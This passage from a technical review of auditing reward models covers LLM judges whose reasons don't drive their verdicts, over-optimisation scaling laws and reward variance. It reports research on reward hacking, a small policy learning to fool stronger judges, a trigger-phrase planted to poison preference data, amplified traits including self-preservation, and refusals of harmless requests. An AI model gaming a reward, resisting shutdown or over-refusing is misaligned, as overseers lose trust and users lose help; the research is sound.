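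In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. The experts preferred the response that named the product and kept each advertisement under 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 chose the same response and gave three of the experts' four reasons. The smaller o3-mini also chose it, but for its emojis, its clear labels and a heading that claimed to respect the limit. The two models had similar accuracy across the benchmark, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower, and even the best models reached only about 0.4 on that measure.

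Training a judge only to choose the better response can make its reasons worse. In a Qwen3 model, rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. When Wang, Liu and colleagues also rewarded agreement with experts' reasons, consistency rose to 37.2%, and the model's average accuracy on two benchmarks was also higher.

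*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a judge reaches the right verdict for reasons that don't match a reference explanation. The table gives results on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written explanations.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Share of these with unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% |
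| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |

Gemini-3-Pro compiled the reference explanations from human reviews and also decided whether each judge's reasons matched them, so its own 5.6% partly measures agreement with itself. Comparing the other judges is more informative. Lai and colleagues trained one policy with RRM-32B and another with the original Qwen3-14B. Rewards rose for both, but the first policy's quality collapsed while the second's kept improving. The judges' accuracy did not predict this difference. The two judges also differ in other ways, so the unsound reasons may not have caused the collapse.

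### Do the reasons determine the verdict?

A judge can give sound reasons that are still rationalisations. It might choose response A because A comes first, then point out a real error in B. Its explanation would agree with the experts', even though the error played no part in its choice.

When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a judge only for giving the experts' reasons, it learned to write them but gave verdicts inconsistent with its own reasoning. A judge that writes an explanation first can therefore still give a verdict that doesn't follow from it.

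Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, test whether a judge's explanation leaves out causes of its verdict. They show the judge two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by an older system that extracts sentences. The texts stay the same, but the judge sees them with no source labels, correct labels, swapped labels or an irrelevant badge. The researchers found that judges' rationalisations shifted substantially with the labels. They separately measure cases in which swapping the labels changes the explanation but not the verdict, so the explanation depends on something that did not decide the verdict.

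Their remedy is to have the judge first write notes on each summary, with quotations from the source, and then score the summaries from those notes without being able to edit them. This made judges markedly less sensitive to the labels. The judge can still write biased notes, but an auditor at least knows what information the scoring step received.

Measurements inside language models suggest that writing an explanation before a score does not ensure that the score depends on the explanation. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a linear probe could predict a model's final answer before the model had written any reasoning. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction changed the answer, and the reasoning that followed sometimes used false premises or led to a different conclusion. These models were answering questions, not judging responses. *Will the Judge Flip?*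 (2026) tested four judges and found that, in all of them, activations before the verdict predict whether it would change if the responses swapped places. The study did not establish that the judges use these activations.

*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) compares judges' stated verdicts with estimates that probes read from their layers. Across 39 judges, the depth at which interventions affected the decision did not predict how much a probe gained (correlation 0.06). A probe can therefore find preference information inside a judge without identifying what decides its verdict.

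A more direct test would be to edit the reasons and then let the judge finish. In the egg example, an auditor could replace "A gives the time clearly" with "A gives the wrong time" and see whether the judge still chooses A. In pointwise mode, the auditor would measure the change in the average grade. Using the same judge and responses in both modes would show whether reasons have more influence on a grade or on a choice. Wang, Liu and colleagues, Lai and colleagues, and Tapwal and colleagues all studied only choices between two texts, so their results don't allow this comparison.

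Even if reasons influence verdicts, a policy may learn to exploit the judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that judges that reason produce better policies than judges that don't. With enough training, however, an eight-billion-parameter policy learned to fool much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

### Named parts in a pairwise model

These designs are readable because they have named parts or written reasons, neither of which requires a scalar output. ArmoRM's parts are named after the qualities that annotators graded separately. A developer could use the same grades to train a pairwise-input model that predicts which of two responses is better on each quality. SARM's features could serve as the coordinates of a General Preference Model, and a model can write reasons before giving either a grade or a choice.

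The form of the output still affects how the parts combine. In ArmoRM, each quality contributes a difference between two ratings, and the weights depend only on the prompt. The total is therefore a difference between two scores, so its preferences can't form a cycle. A pairwise model could instead decide which response wins on each quality and then count the wins. Suppose it ranks three responses on three equally important qualities.

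| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Tone | C | A | B |

Suppose response A beats response B on correctness and tone, B beats C on correctness and brevity, and C beats A on brevity and tone. No single score for each response can reproduce these results, and the outcome of training would still depend on what each response is compared against, but an auditor can see which qualities decided each comparison.

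## Whether an inspected reward model predicts the trained policy

Developers inspect a reward model mainly to predict how a policy trained on it will behave. Experiments that go on to train the policy show a looser link between the two than Nadaf assumes. Nadaf writes that if the reward model encodes the wrong preferences, "an optimised policy inherits those preferences exactly, often amplified". But training moves the policy towards responses that no auditor has scored, and it favours responses whose scores are mistakenly high. The result also depends on the starting policy, because training mostly reinforces what that policy already writes occasionally.

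### Optimising against an imperfect copy

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied these errors with a model in place of human judges. A six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, the "gold" standard, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on these labels and then optimised a policy against each proxy. Because the gold score defined the true reward in this setup, they could measure the gap between a policy's proxy score and its true score.

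They optimised in two ways, with PPO and by keeping the best of $n$ sampled responses (best-of-n). In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

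Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold score. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a proxy score one point higher then still raises the gold score, by half a point on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers are better throughout that data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping. An auditor could correctly report that both the proxy and the annotators reward length without foreseeing this problem.

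Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their errors grew more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. PPO also moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for a similar gain, so an auditor can't judge how heavily a policy has been optimised from the KL distance alone.

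The set-up leaves out a further source of error, because the gold model is itself an imperfect copy of what people want.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model, and with more data

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but it can over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL distance but did not stop the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

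Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they found no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached. This peak grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

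This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 57.1% for growth proportional to $M$. Using $\log M$ without the square root explained 99.0%, so the experiment rules out fast growth more firmly than it establishes the square root.

Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gain in gold reward. If gold scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, the policy stays within a KL divergence $K$ of its starting point, and a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt, then

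$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit. An auditor who knows $M$ and $K$ therefore has a warning sign that a policy has gone further than its data can support. The sign is only rough because the derivation assumes that every response has an independent gold score, so that judging one response reveals nothing about a similar one, whereas real reward models generalise between responses. The experiments also selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy.

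### What the starting policy can learn from

Over-optimisation concerns what happens when training goes too far. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, ask how fast it gets going. Take a simple policy that stores one adjustable number, a logit, for each response. Ignoring the KL penalty, a training step changes the logit of response $y$ in proportion to

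$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\big[r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's current average reward on the prompt. In this invented case, the policy writes response C once in a million attempts.

| Response | Probability | Reward | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.50 | −0.0048 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.52 | +0.0048 |
| C | 0.000001 | 5.00 | +0.0000045 |

C has by far the highest reward, but training pushes the policy towards B about a thousand times more strongly than towards C. At the exact optimum with a KL penalty of 0.1, C would have nearly all the probability. An auditor who searched for the highest-scoring response would find C and be right about the optimum, but would mispredict the outcome of a short training run.

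Even the push towards B is weak, because A and B score almost the same. Razin and colleagues measure this with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores a reward model gives the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that low reward variance slows training. The time needed for any given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer.

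Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model can give scores with almost no variance. To test whether this matters, Razin and colleagues treated the scores of ArmoRM, the model with 19 named ratings, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the starting policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They also made a perfectly accurate model by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. The table shows some of these models, all normalised to the same scale.

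| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

A reward model whose scores were squeezed close together raised the true reward of a 2.8-billion-parameter policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall.

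After one pass of training, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The average of the two measures had a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so the negative correlation with accuracy isn't a general rule. They do show that an auditor needs more than an accuracy score to predict how much a policy will improve.

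Reward variance also depends on the policy. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several starting policies with four public reward models, and different reward models gave the best result for different policies. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in its own reward, but not the largest rise in the true reward.

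The optimisation method also matters. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best one for it, however close together its scores are.

### A bias that travels with quality

Even an auditor who knows exactly how a reward model treats a feature may wrongly predict whether training will make the policy show that feature more or less. To show this, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to give two kinds of answer when a prompt contained the phrase "can you": helpful, safe answers that kept mentioning "AI" whatever the subject, and poor or harmful answers that didn't mention it. The policy mentioned "AI" in 42.4% of its answers to prompts with the phrase and 11.8% of its answers to other prompts.

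Hahm and colleagues then ran the usual steps of RLHF on this policy. They drew four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and kept the best and worst as a pair. Only the chosen response mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%. When two responses differed in little else, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so a preference for the word does not explain the imbalance. Twenty people who judged responses to 1,000 prompts produced a similar imbalance, with only the chosen response mentioning "AI" in 36.05% of pairs and only the rejected one in 1.31%.

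A reward model trained on these comparisons could not separate the word "AI" from quality. On new pairs with matched content, it gave the response with "AI" the higher score 76.9% of the time. PPO and DPO both raised the policy's bias rate, the share of its answers that mentioned "AI", from 19.4% to 100%. Best-of-n raised it from 20% with one sample to 60% with 16. An auditor who ran the paired test would have expected these increases.

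The same test was misleading for four public reward models that had not been trained on the tampered data. All four usually scored the response without "AI" higher in matched pairs. But when Hahm and colleagues used each model to select among the tampering policy's responses, the bias rate rose with the number of samples in all four cases.

| Reward model | Scores "AI" higher in matched pairs | Average reward of the policy's responses with "AI" | Average reward of those without |
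|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 24.2% | −6.34 | −37.4 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | 12.9% | 6.43 | −0.11 |
| QRM | 30.3% | 2.44 | 1.42 |

SARM computes its score from sparse features, so the difficulty remains even when a reward model has a readable design. The two measurements are consistent because the paired test holds quality fixed, while the word and quality are correlated in the policy's own responses.

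Suppose a reward model gives a good answer five points and a poor one none, and subtracts one point for mentioning "AI". The policy writes good answers with "AI" 49% of the time (score 4), good answers without it 1% of the time (score 5), and poor answers without it 50% of the time (score 0). If two responses differ only in whether they mention "AI", the one that does scores one point lower. But the policy's responses with "AI" average 4, and those without it average about 0.1.

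Best-of-n selects a response containing "AI" whenever the sample includes at least one such response and no good answer without the word. This happens with probability $0.99^n - 0.5^n$.

| Samples drawn | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected response mentions "AI" | 49% | 90% | 85% | 53% | 8% |

The bias grows quickly with sample size, then shrinks once the sample is large enough to include a rare good answer without the word "AI". The paired test predicts the table's results for large samples, and the averages predict its results for small ones. If the policy never wrote a good answer without "AI", the bias rate would rise towards 100% and not fall again.

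This holds more generally for the early stage of optimisation. Let $b$ be the bias rate, and reweight the policy's responses by $e^{\lambda r}$, as the KL-regularised objective does with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. At the start, the bias rate changes at the rate

$$\frac{db}{d\lambda}\bigg|_{\lambda=0} = b(1-b)\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big),$$

where the two averages are over the policy's own responses to one prompt. An auditor can estimate all of this by sampling from the policy before any training, with no need to open the reward model.

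Further experiments support the explanation. Hahm and colleagues built a policy whose answers containing "AI" were only slightly better than the others, and choosing the best of 16 samples still raised its bias rate from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds of answer were about equally good, the bias rate did not rise. Removing the trigger phrase, so that the link between "AI" and quality held on every prompt, raised the rate from 45.4% to 97.2%. Best-of-n sampling also amplified nine other planted traits, including sexist claims, promotion of Coca-Cola and expressions of self-preservation.

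Hahm and colleagues deliberately trained these policies, and say it is an open question whether such a strong link arises in ordinary training. A weaker link could arise, for instance, if a model's most careful answers are also its most long-winded.

### Reward models meant to resist hacking

Hahm and colleagues also tried three methods other researchers had designed to make reward models more robust. InfoRM compresses the model's internal representation to discard whatever doesn't help predict preferences. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. RRM adds comparisons in which the losing response is a good answer to a different prompt, so that both responses have the general marks of a good answer.

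| Reward model | Scores "AI" higher in matched pairs | Highest bias rate under PPO | Reward gap in the policy's samples, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.9% | 100% | 2.2 |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% | 2.3 |
| WARM | 96.8% | 100% | 2.2 |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% | 2.1 |

All three reward models scored responses containing "AI" higher in most matched pairs. The word predicts the labels in this dataset, so InfoRM's compression would not be expected to remove it. RRM's extra comparisons reduced the imbalance, but "AI" still appeared only in the chosen response in 10.32% of pairs and only in the rejected response in 4.11%.

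InfoRM and RRM slowed the rise of the bias under PPO, but the resulting policies were of lower quality. They beat the starting policy in 64% and 70% of comparisons, while WARM's policy beat it in more than 90%. The paired test didn't predict the lower bias, since InfoRM failed it more badly than the standard model did and yet produced a less biased policy.

The last column gives the average score gap between responses with and without "AI", divided by the overall spread of each model's scores. This ratio is nearly the same for all four models, and their bias rates rose almost identically under best-of-n. Scoring the policy's own responses predicted the best-of-n results well, as expected, because best-of-n only selects among such responses, but it didn't predict how the PPO results would differ between the models.

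Repeating the whole cycle with fresh comparisons reduced the bias only in the fourth and fifth rounds. By then, both options in most pairs mentioned "AI", so the word no longer distinguished the preferred option from the rejected one. Quality also rose more slowly in the fifth round.

Hahm and colleagues propose a warning test that examines the policy and the reward model together. It draws 512 responses to a prompt and checks whether they fall into two separate groups, one scoring higher than the other. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampering policy and two for an ordinary policy. "Can you" was the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts, so the test can provide a clue to the trigger, though only 44% of those prompts contained it.

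### Audits set against outcomes

The same study comes close to testing prediction directly, because it applies reward models to responses from policies that behave differently. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, on general conversations, so that "AI" had no clear link with quality in their answers. When SARM selected from 16 of these policies' responses instead of four, the bias rate fell from 15.6% to 13.4% for Qwen and from 17.6% to 14.8% for Llama. With the tampering policy, selection by SARM had raised the bias rate. The paired test on SARM therefore predicted the direction of change correctly for the ordinary policies but not for the tampering policy.

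They then trained new reward models on the tampered comparisons, starting from the two ordinary models, and used them for PPO. When each policy's answers were at their best, the bias rate had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama. An auditor who knew how one-sided the comparisons were would have predicted the direction of the change but not its size, since the same comparisons had taken the tampering policy's bias rate to 100%.

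Hahm and colleagues report each audit alongside its outcome, but don't turn the audits into numerical forecasts. Most of the other cases discussed so far start with the policy's behaviour and work back to the reward, as when OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward. Michaud and colleagues audited a reward network before training on it, but the wrong rule they found did the policies little harm.

Nadaf's library includes paired tests for length, confidence, formatting, sycophancy and repetition. Like the keyword test, they measure how much each feature changes the reward model's score when the rest of the response is held fixed. An auditor would also need samples from a policy to forecast its behaviour.

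How an auditor summarises those samples also matters. Fein and colleagues point out that many length corrections target a statistic pooled over all prompts, and that success on it may not carry over to best-of-n, which compares responses to a single prompt. If difficult questions receive both longer answers and higher scores, length and reward will be correlated across the dataset even when longer answers to the same question score no higher. Training on that reward would not encourage longer answers.

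### The same preferences in a pairwise-input model

The mechanism in *Alignment Tampering* doesn't depend on a scalar score. A pairwise-input model whose log-odds equal the score differences in the invented example would pass the paired test, because it gives a good answer without "AI" a 73% chance of beating a good answer with "AI". But it also gives a good answer with "AI" a 98% chance of beating a poor answer without it. Since half of the policy's answers are poor, answers with "AI" have the higher average win rate, and early training will favour them.

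After long training, the two designs can produce different policies. Good answers without "AI" start out 49 times rarer than those with it, but score one point higher. With a KL penalty of 0.1, that point multiplies their odds by $e^{10}$ under the scalar reward, so the exact optimum mentions "AI" in only 0.2% of answers. In self-play with the same penalty, the one-point advantage becomes a difference in win rate of 0.23, which multiplies the odds by only $e^{2.3}$, or about 10, so the equilibrium policy still mentions "AI" in about 82% of its answers.

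The two models encode identical preferences, which an inspection of either would reveal. The policies differ because scores are unbounded, whereas a win rate can't exceed one. Lowering the self-play penalty to about 0.023 would make the two policies roughly match, so an auditor can't apply a forecast for one design to the other without converting the penalty.

Self-play also gives developers no rising proxy score to plot, because a policy that plays against itself always wins half the time, however much its answers change. Gao and colleagues had a proxy score that rose throughout training, and comparing it with the gold score exposed the over-optimisation. To measure how much the policy has improved according to the preference model, developers have to compare its responses with those of a fixed opponent, such as the starting policy, and have people judge a sample of the same pairs.

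## Recovering the objective from the trained policy

An auditor may have no reward model to inspect, because developers can keep theirs private and DPO never produces a separate one. The auditor can instead start from the finished policy and work out what reward would explain its behaviour.

### Reading a reward from probabilities

The formula behind DPO recovers the reward from any policy that is the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective. The reward for a response is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, plus a constant for each prompt.

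Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training raises the probability of response A from 0.2 to 0.4 while lowering that of response B from 0.1 to 0.05. The constant cancels, and the gap in reward is

$$0.1\left(\log\frac{0.4}{0.2} - \log\frac{0.05}{0.1}\right) = 0.1 \times 1.386 = 0.139.$$

If the reward is a Bradley–Terry score, this means that about 53.5% of people prefer A.

The calculation requires $\beta$. The same change in probabilities implies a gap of 0.014 if $\beta$ was 0.01, but if $\beta$ was 1 it implies a gap of 1.39, which means 80% of people prefer A. An auditor who doesn't know $\beta$ can still rank the responses to a prompt, but can't tell a mild preference from a strong one.

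Losing the reference policy is worse. The trained policy writes A eight times as often as B, but the reference policy already wrote A twice as often. An auditor who attributed the whole eightfold ratio to training would compute a gap of 0.208. If the reference probabilities had instead been 0.6 and 0.02, the same trained policy would imply a gap of −0.132, in favour of B. The auditor also needs the right reference, because comparing the trained policy with the original pretrained model would mix the effects of preference training with those of any earlier fine-tuning.

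Stopping training early can distort the recovered reward, because policy-gradient training changes the probabilities of common responses much faster than those of rare ones. In the earlier example of a policy that writes its best response once in a million attempts, an auditor who applied the formula after the first training step would rank a mediocre response first. Early stopping would do little harm if it shrank every log-ratio by the same factor, since that would be equivalent to using a larger $\beta$.

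After self-play against a pairwise-input preference model has converged, the same calculation, with the penalty $\tau$ replacing $\beta$, recovers the difference between two responses' win rates against the finished policy. With $\tau = 0.1$, the result of 0.139 would mean A's win rate is 13.9 percentage points higher than B's. An auditor can't tell from the probabilities alone whether the original signal was a score or a win rate. A difference larger than one would rule out a win rate, but the auditor can't compute the difference without knowing the penalty.

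### Is DPO transparent?

Rafailov and colleagues write that in DPO "the policy network represents both the language model and the (implicit) reward". One could argue from this that DPO is more transparent than PPO. With PPO, an auditor may understand the reward model perfectly and still misjudge the policy, because training may stop early or the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. With DPO, the implicit reward always matches the policy, even if training stops early. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model can be written in DPO's form, as the scaled log-ratio of some policy to the reference policy, up to a constant for each prompt.

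A policy's implicit reward matches the policy by definition. Even a policy fine-tuned on cake recipes or random text has an implicit reward that matches it perfectly. If an auditor asks why a policy has begun to flatter users, saying that flattering responses have a higher implicit reward only restates that they have become more probable. It does not independently explain the change, and no behaviour of the policy could prove it wrong.

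The log-ratio is still a useful measurement, even though this reply refutes the claim that DPO explains its policies. It separates what training changed from what the reference policy already did, and the mixture-weighted log-ratio builds on it to find the largest changes. An auditor shouldn't use the log-ratio to predict what a policy will write, since a policy can rank a correct answer highly without being able to write one.

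A recovered reward explains more if it is simpler than the policy and could turn out to be wrong. For example, an auditor might propose that directness is worth one point and flattery minus half a point, then check whether these values predict the log-ratios on new prompts. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to search for a simple reward function like this from behaviour.

### A toxicity reward recovered from small models

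Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to two Pythia language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first used PPO to make the models less toxic, with a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they already knew the reward they were trying to recover. To recover it, they froze a base model and trained a linear reward head on its hidden states to score non-toxic text above toxic text by a margin. The recovered reward distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger.

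These figures are weak evidence about whether an objective can be recovered from a policy's behaviour. The head learned from 1,500 sentences that already had toxicity labels, and the test used 500 more from the same dataset. The head labelled the sentences slightly more accurately than the classifier it was meant to recover, which suggests that it learned toxicity from the labels rather than learning the classifier's preferences.

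In a smaller demonstration using the models' own outputs, Joselowitz and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model to complete sentences of the form "The … is …" with inoffensive adjectives, then contrasted its completions with those from before this training. The recovered reward had a recall of 90% and a precision of 75%, but its ranking agreed only moderately with the true one (Kendall's τ of 0.40). But they kept only non-toxic completions from the trained model and toxic ones from the earlier version, so an auditor who didn't already suspect that the objective concerned toxicity couldn't have sorted the outputs this way.

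New policies trained on the recovered rewards were about as toxic as those trained with the original classifier. On a standard set of prompts, the smaller model's probability of a toxic response was 12.4% before RLHF, 6.7% after RLHF with the original classifier and 6.2% with the recovered reward. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. Training on any competent toxicity detector might give similar results, so the test can't distinguish the original reward from another that also penalises toxicity.

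Many different rewards fitted the policy equally well, a problem known as non-identifiability. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward model after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these models classified text about equally well but assigned quite different rewards. Some penalised toxic text heavily, while others gave large bonuses to non-toxic text. The researchers see this range as a strength because it may reflect the variety of human preferences. For an audit, it is better understood as missing evidence, since a single classifier supplied the reward used to train the policy. Some of the differences may be harmless, because adding a constant to every reward does not change which outputs are favoured.

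### Measuring the ambiguity

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) follow up this work by estimating a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. Their reward is a weighted sum of features from a fixed text encoder. They pair each response from the trained policy with one from the baseline policy, treat the trained policy's response as preferred under a Bradley–Terry model, and update the distribution over the weights in successive rounds. If the distribution narrows, they conclude that the reward has become less ambiguous. They then train the baseline policy on the average reward and report a reduction in toxicity comparable to that from training on the original classifier.

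The distribution can become narrower even when the evidence hasn't settled the question. To keep the calculation manageable, Bou and colleagues treat the uncertainty in each weight as independent of the others. But if insults and capital letters always appear together in the policies' outputs, the data can determine the sum of their two weights but not how to divide it between them.

A simplified Gaussian version shows how misleading the independence assumption can be. Each weight has a variance of 1 before any data, and the data raise the precision (the reciprocal of variance) of each from 1 to 100. The independent approximation then gives the difference between the weights a variance of 0.02, but the true variance is still 2, the same as before the data. The auditor would seem to know which feature the reward penalises, even though the data contain no information about it.

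*Learning from Failures* (2025) also tries to narrow the range of rewards by emphasising pairs that the recovered reward ranks incorrectly or with low confidence. These pairs probably help when they separate features that usually occur together, as an insult in lower case separates insults from capital letters. If the policies never produce such a pair, an auditor can write one and compare its probability under the two policies.

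Another approach is to fix a short list of candidate values in advance. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, asked language models what a speaker would say about, for instance, someone's cake that deserved one star out of five. From the models' choices, the researchers estimated how heavily each model weighed being informative, being kind, and appearing to balance the two in a particular way.

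They applied this to eight training runs that combined two base models, two preference datasets, and either DPO or PPO. The weights changed most in the first quarter of preference training, and the base model appeared to influence them more than the dataset or the algorithm did. Because these weights describe the whole policy, including what it inherited from the base model, an auditor can't treat them as the objective of the preference training. Comparing the weights before and after preference training would come closer to that objective.

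### IR³ and the repair of a recovered reward

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, recover a reward without sorting responses by a known quality. For each prompt, they draw one response from the policy after RLHF and four from the policy before it. A network $R$ scores all five, and training teaches it to identify the response from the later policy. Its estimated probability that response $i$ is the right one is

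$$\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{4} e^{R(x,y_j)}}.$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best possible score is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. In the first example of this section, the gap would be 1.39 instead of 0.139, because the method has no access to $\beta$ and so can't scale the log-ratio by it. This reward and DPO's measure the same log-ratio, though Beigi and colleagues contrast the two and describe DPO's as "inextricably coupled" to the policy's own probabilities. In practice, this method differs because it needs only samples from the two policies and produces a separate network with a linear reward head.

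To check the result, Beigi and colleagues recovered rewards from policies they had trained on five known reward models. The Spearman rank correlation between the recovered and original rewards ranged from 0.81 for ArmoRM to 0.89, although they claim in their introduction that it was at least 0.89 for every model. They also trained new policies on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new policies' responses to those of the original policies in 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

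Beigi and colleagues used DPO to train a model to prefer the later policy's responses, and this reproduced the behaviour slightly better than the recovered reward did (49.6% compared with 48.1%). Copying a policy's behaviour therefore doesn't require a readable reward, and a successful copy isn't evidence that an auditor has interpreted the reward correctly.

To interpret the recovered score, Beigi and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to split it into features. They collect examples of reward hacking and flag every feature whose average contribution to these examples is more than two standard deviations above normal. They found 22 features for excessive length, including restatement and unnecessary caveats, and 19 for excessive caution, including stock refusals.

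The flagged features identified hacked responses with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward and 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules such as length. Beigi and colleagues then trained the policies further on a reward that penalised those features. The results below compare this further training with ordinary PPO and with InfoRM, the compression method that Hahm and colleagues also tested.

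| Measure | Ordinary PPO | InfoRM | Flagged features penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between proxy and true reward | 1.86 | 1.08 | 0.41 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 23.4% | 14.5% | 8.2% |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 89.8% | 90.5% | 91.2% |

The repair is better evidence than the detection rates, because penalising the features changed what the policy did. But the repair doesn't prove that the original reward model used the same features. Beigi and colleagues concede that several rewards can produce the same policy, and aim only for one that faithfully explains the change in behaviour. They also acknowledge that someone has to know what the hacking looks like to collect the 100 to 500 examples of it, so the method is less suited to problems nobody has anticipated.

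A recovered reward can also get the sign of a preference wrong. In the earlier invented example, the policy mentions "AI" in nearly all its good answers, and the actual reward gives five points for a good answer but subtracts one for mentioning "AI". Choosing the best of four samples has the following effect.

| Response | Reward | Share before | Share after | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
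| Good, without "AI" | 5 | 1% | 3.9% | 1.37 |
| Good, with "AI" | 4 | 49% | 89.8% | 0.61 |
| Poor, without "AI" | 0 | 50% | 6.3% | −2.08 |

The log-ratios rank the three kinds of response correctly. But an auditor who looked only at whether responses contain the word would see the share that do rise from 49% to 90%, and conclude that the reward favours it. A network trained on samples could make the same mistake. In 1,000 responses from each policy, only about 10 before training and 39 after would be good answers without the word, so the network would have little evidence that the word lowers the reward.

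### Audits of models with planted objectives

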